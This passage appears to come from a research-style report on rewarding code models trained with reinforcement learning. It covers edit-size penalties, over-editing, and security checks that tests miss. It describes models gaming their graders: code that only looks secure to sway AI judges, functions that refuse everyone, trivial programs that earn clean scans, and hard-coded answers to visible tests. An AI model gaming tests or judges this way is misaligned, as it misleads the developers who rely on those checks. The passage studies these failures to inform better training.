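After supervised fine-tuning, the model did very well on familiar bugs, but it had mostly learned to undo the particular changes in its training data. It failed more than half of the new tasks and lost nearly half of its general coding ability. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on repair size produced small repairs and avoided both problems. When the reward was for correctness alone, the model passed 73.5% of the new tasks with an excess of 0.189. Adding the penalty reduced the excess by almost three-quarters without lowering the success rate.

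The penalty works because it gives different scores to attempts that the tests score the same. In the earlier example of eight passing attempts, four with a pointless guard, every advantage was 0. If the guard adds 0.05 to the excess, the attempts with it score 0.05 and the others 0.10. The average is 0.075, so the attempts without the guard get an advantage of +0.025 and those with it get −0.025, which pushes training toward code without the guard.

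The effect carried over to real bugs in Java, a language the training didn't include. The small model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its success rate hardly changed (7.4% before, 7.0% after). But those success rates are very low, and the largest model the researchers trained had 14 billion parameters. The result shows that a model can learn restraint, but it's less certain how well the same reward would work on a large agent that edits many files.

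Rewarding only correctness may contribute to over-editing. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes training a model this way on Python and Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. As training went on, the model's repairs were correct more often, but they also became larger. The researchers conclude that the model was rewriting large parts of the code until it hit on a working version, rather than learning to locate the bug.

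No human or AI judge scored how the code looked, so appearance can't explain this growth in edit size. The growth also shows a limit of the silent-fork argument, which holds that if extra work doesn't affect the reward, training leaves the amount of extra work unchanged. Here a large rewrite presumably did affect the reward by raising the chance of passing. But the experiment measured the size of edits, and a large rewrite may contain no unnecessary checks.

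### How a penalty can remove the wrong checks

In Zhu and colleagues' scheme, a repair that passes the tests but has an excess above 0.3 scores lower than one that fails. For a function of 100 tokens with a one-token bug, about 44 surplus tokens, only a few lines, are enough to exceed that limit. A trainer who cares about working software might find this penalty too harsh.

The scheme is safer than it sounds, because the researchers knew the right repair. Some of their bugs damaged a guard, such as a test for an empty list. The model is not penalized for restoring that guard, because the formula subtracts the known repair, which includes it.

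In ordinary development nobody knows the smallest correct change in advance, so a simple penalty on size would also penalize needed checks. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the web page from an earlier section that shows a customer an invoice. All eight pass the tests, but only four check whether the invoice belongs to the customer, which no test covers. A size penalty lowers the scores of the four secure versions, so training makes the check less likely, by the same arithmetic as for the pointless guard.

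Penalising complexity directly can also increase it. When Zhu and colleagues added such a penalty to the reward, the excess on new bugs was 0.151, compared with 0.050 without it, and the repairs added about four times as much complexity. They suspect the measure was too coarse for such small repairs.

Reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* found that, on mathematics questions, some of the best current reward models have overcorrected for length. A reward model that penalized long code would probably penalize an essential permission check as much as a useless one, unless it could tell them apart.

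### Rewarding what a program does

The opposite remedy is to reward security. But if the grader gives points for visible security features, a model can earn them with code that only looks secure. The function in Deng and colleagues' audit that was presented as encrypting login tokens, but only converted them to a reversible encoding, has the right name and is called in the right place. Comments and surface features easily sway AI judges, so an AI judge might well give this function credit.

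A test of behaviour is harder to satisfy that way. Consider the function from the previous section that decides whether someone may read a medical record. The test below disconnects the permission service and then asks on behalf of a user with no rights:

```python
def test_refuses_when_service_is_down():
    permissions.disconnect()
    assert may_read(stranger, record) is False
```

The version that fails open returns `True` and fails the test. Comments, log messages and reassuring function names don't change that result, because the test doesn't examine the source code. But a function that refuses everybody would pass, and writing one is the easiest way to gain security at the expense of the task. The reward must therefore also depend on an ordinary test in which a doctor with permission opens the record.

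Le and colleagues' experiment supports judging code by its behaviour, because feedback from real attacks improved results on hidden tests and feedback from an AI judge didn't. The researchers used the feedback to guide repairs rather than to train a model, but a training reward based on the judge's score would probably have the same weakness.

Static analysis falls between reading code and running it. An analyser applies fixed rules, so flattering comments usually don't affect it, and it can examine code that nobody has set up to run. But it can miss a deleted check, as the SCAFFOLD-CEGIS experiments showed. A model rewarded for a clean scan could also learn to write trivial programs, as some models in Kadam's review did, or to write code in a form that the analyser can't analyse.

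Tests of behaviour can also miss problems, such as a guessable fallback key or a patch that blocks only one attack, because they cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. If the model can see the tests during training, it may learn to handle only those cases, which is why Anthropic's prompt about tests also forbids hard-coded answers.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary testing and review can miss. The researchers measured 30 changes that coding agents had made to speed up software and that maintainers had accepted. Only 18 met the researchers' standard for improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The study concerns speed, not security, but a reward that relied on those tests would have given all 14 the maximum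 score.

Behavioural tests can't detect a guard that never has any effect, because the program behaves the same without it. To discourage such guards, trainers need another signal, such as the size of the edit. Penalising larger edits is safe only if the tests already fail when a necessary check is missing.
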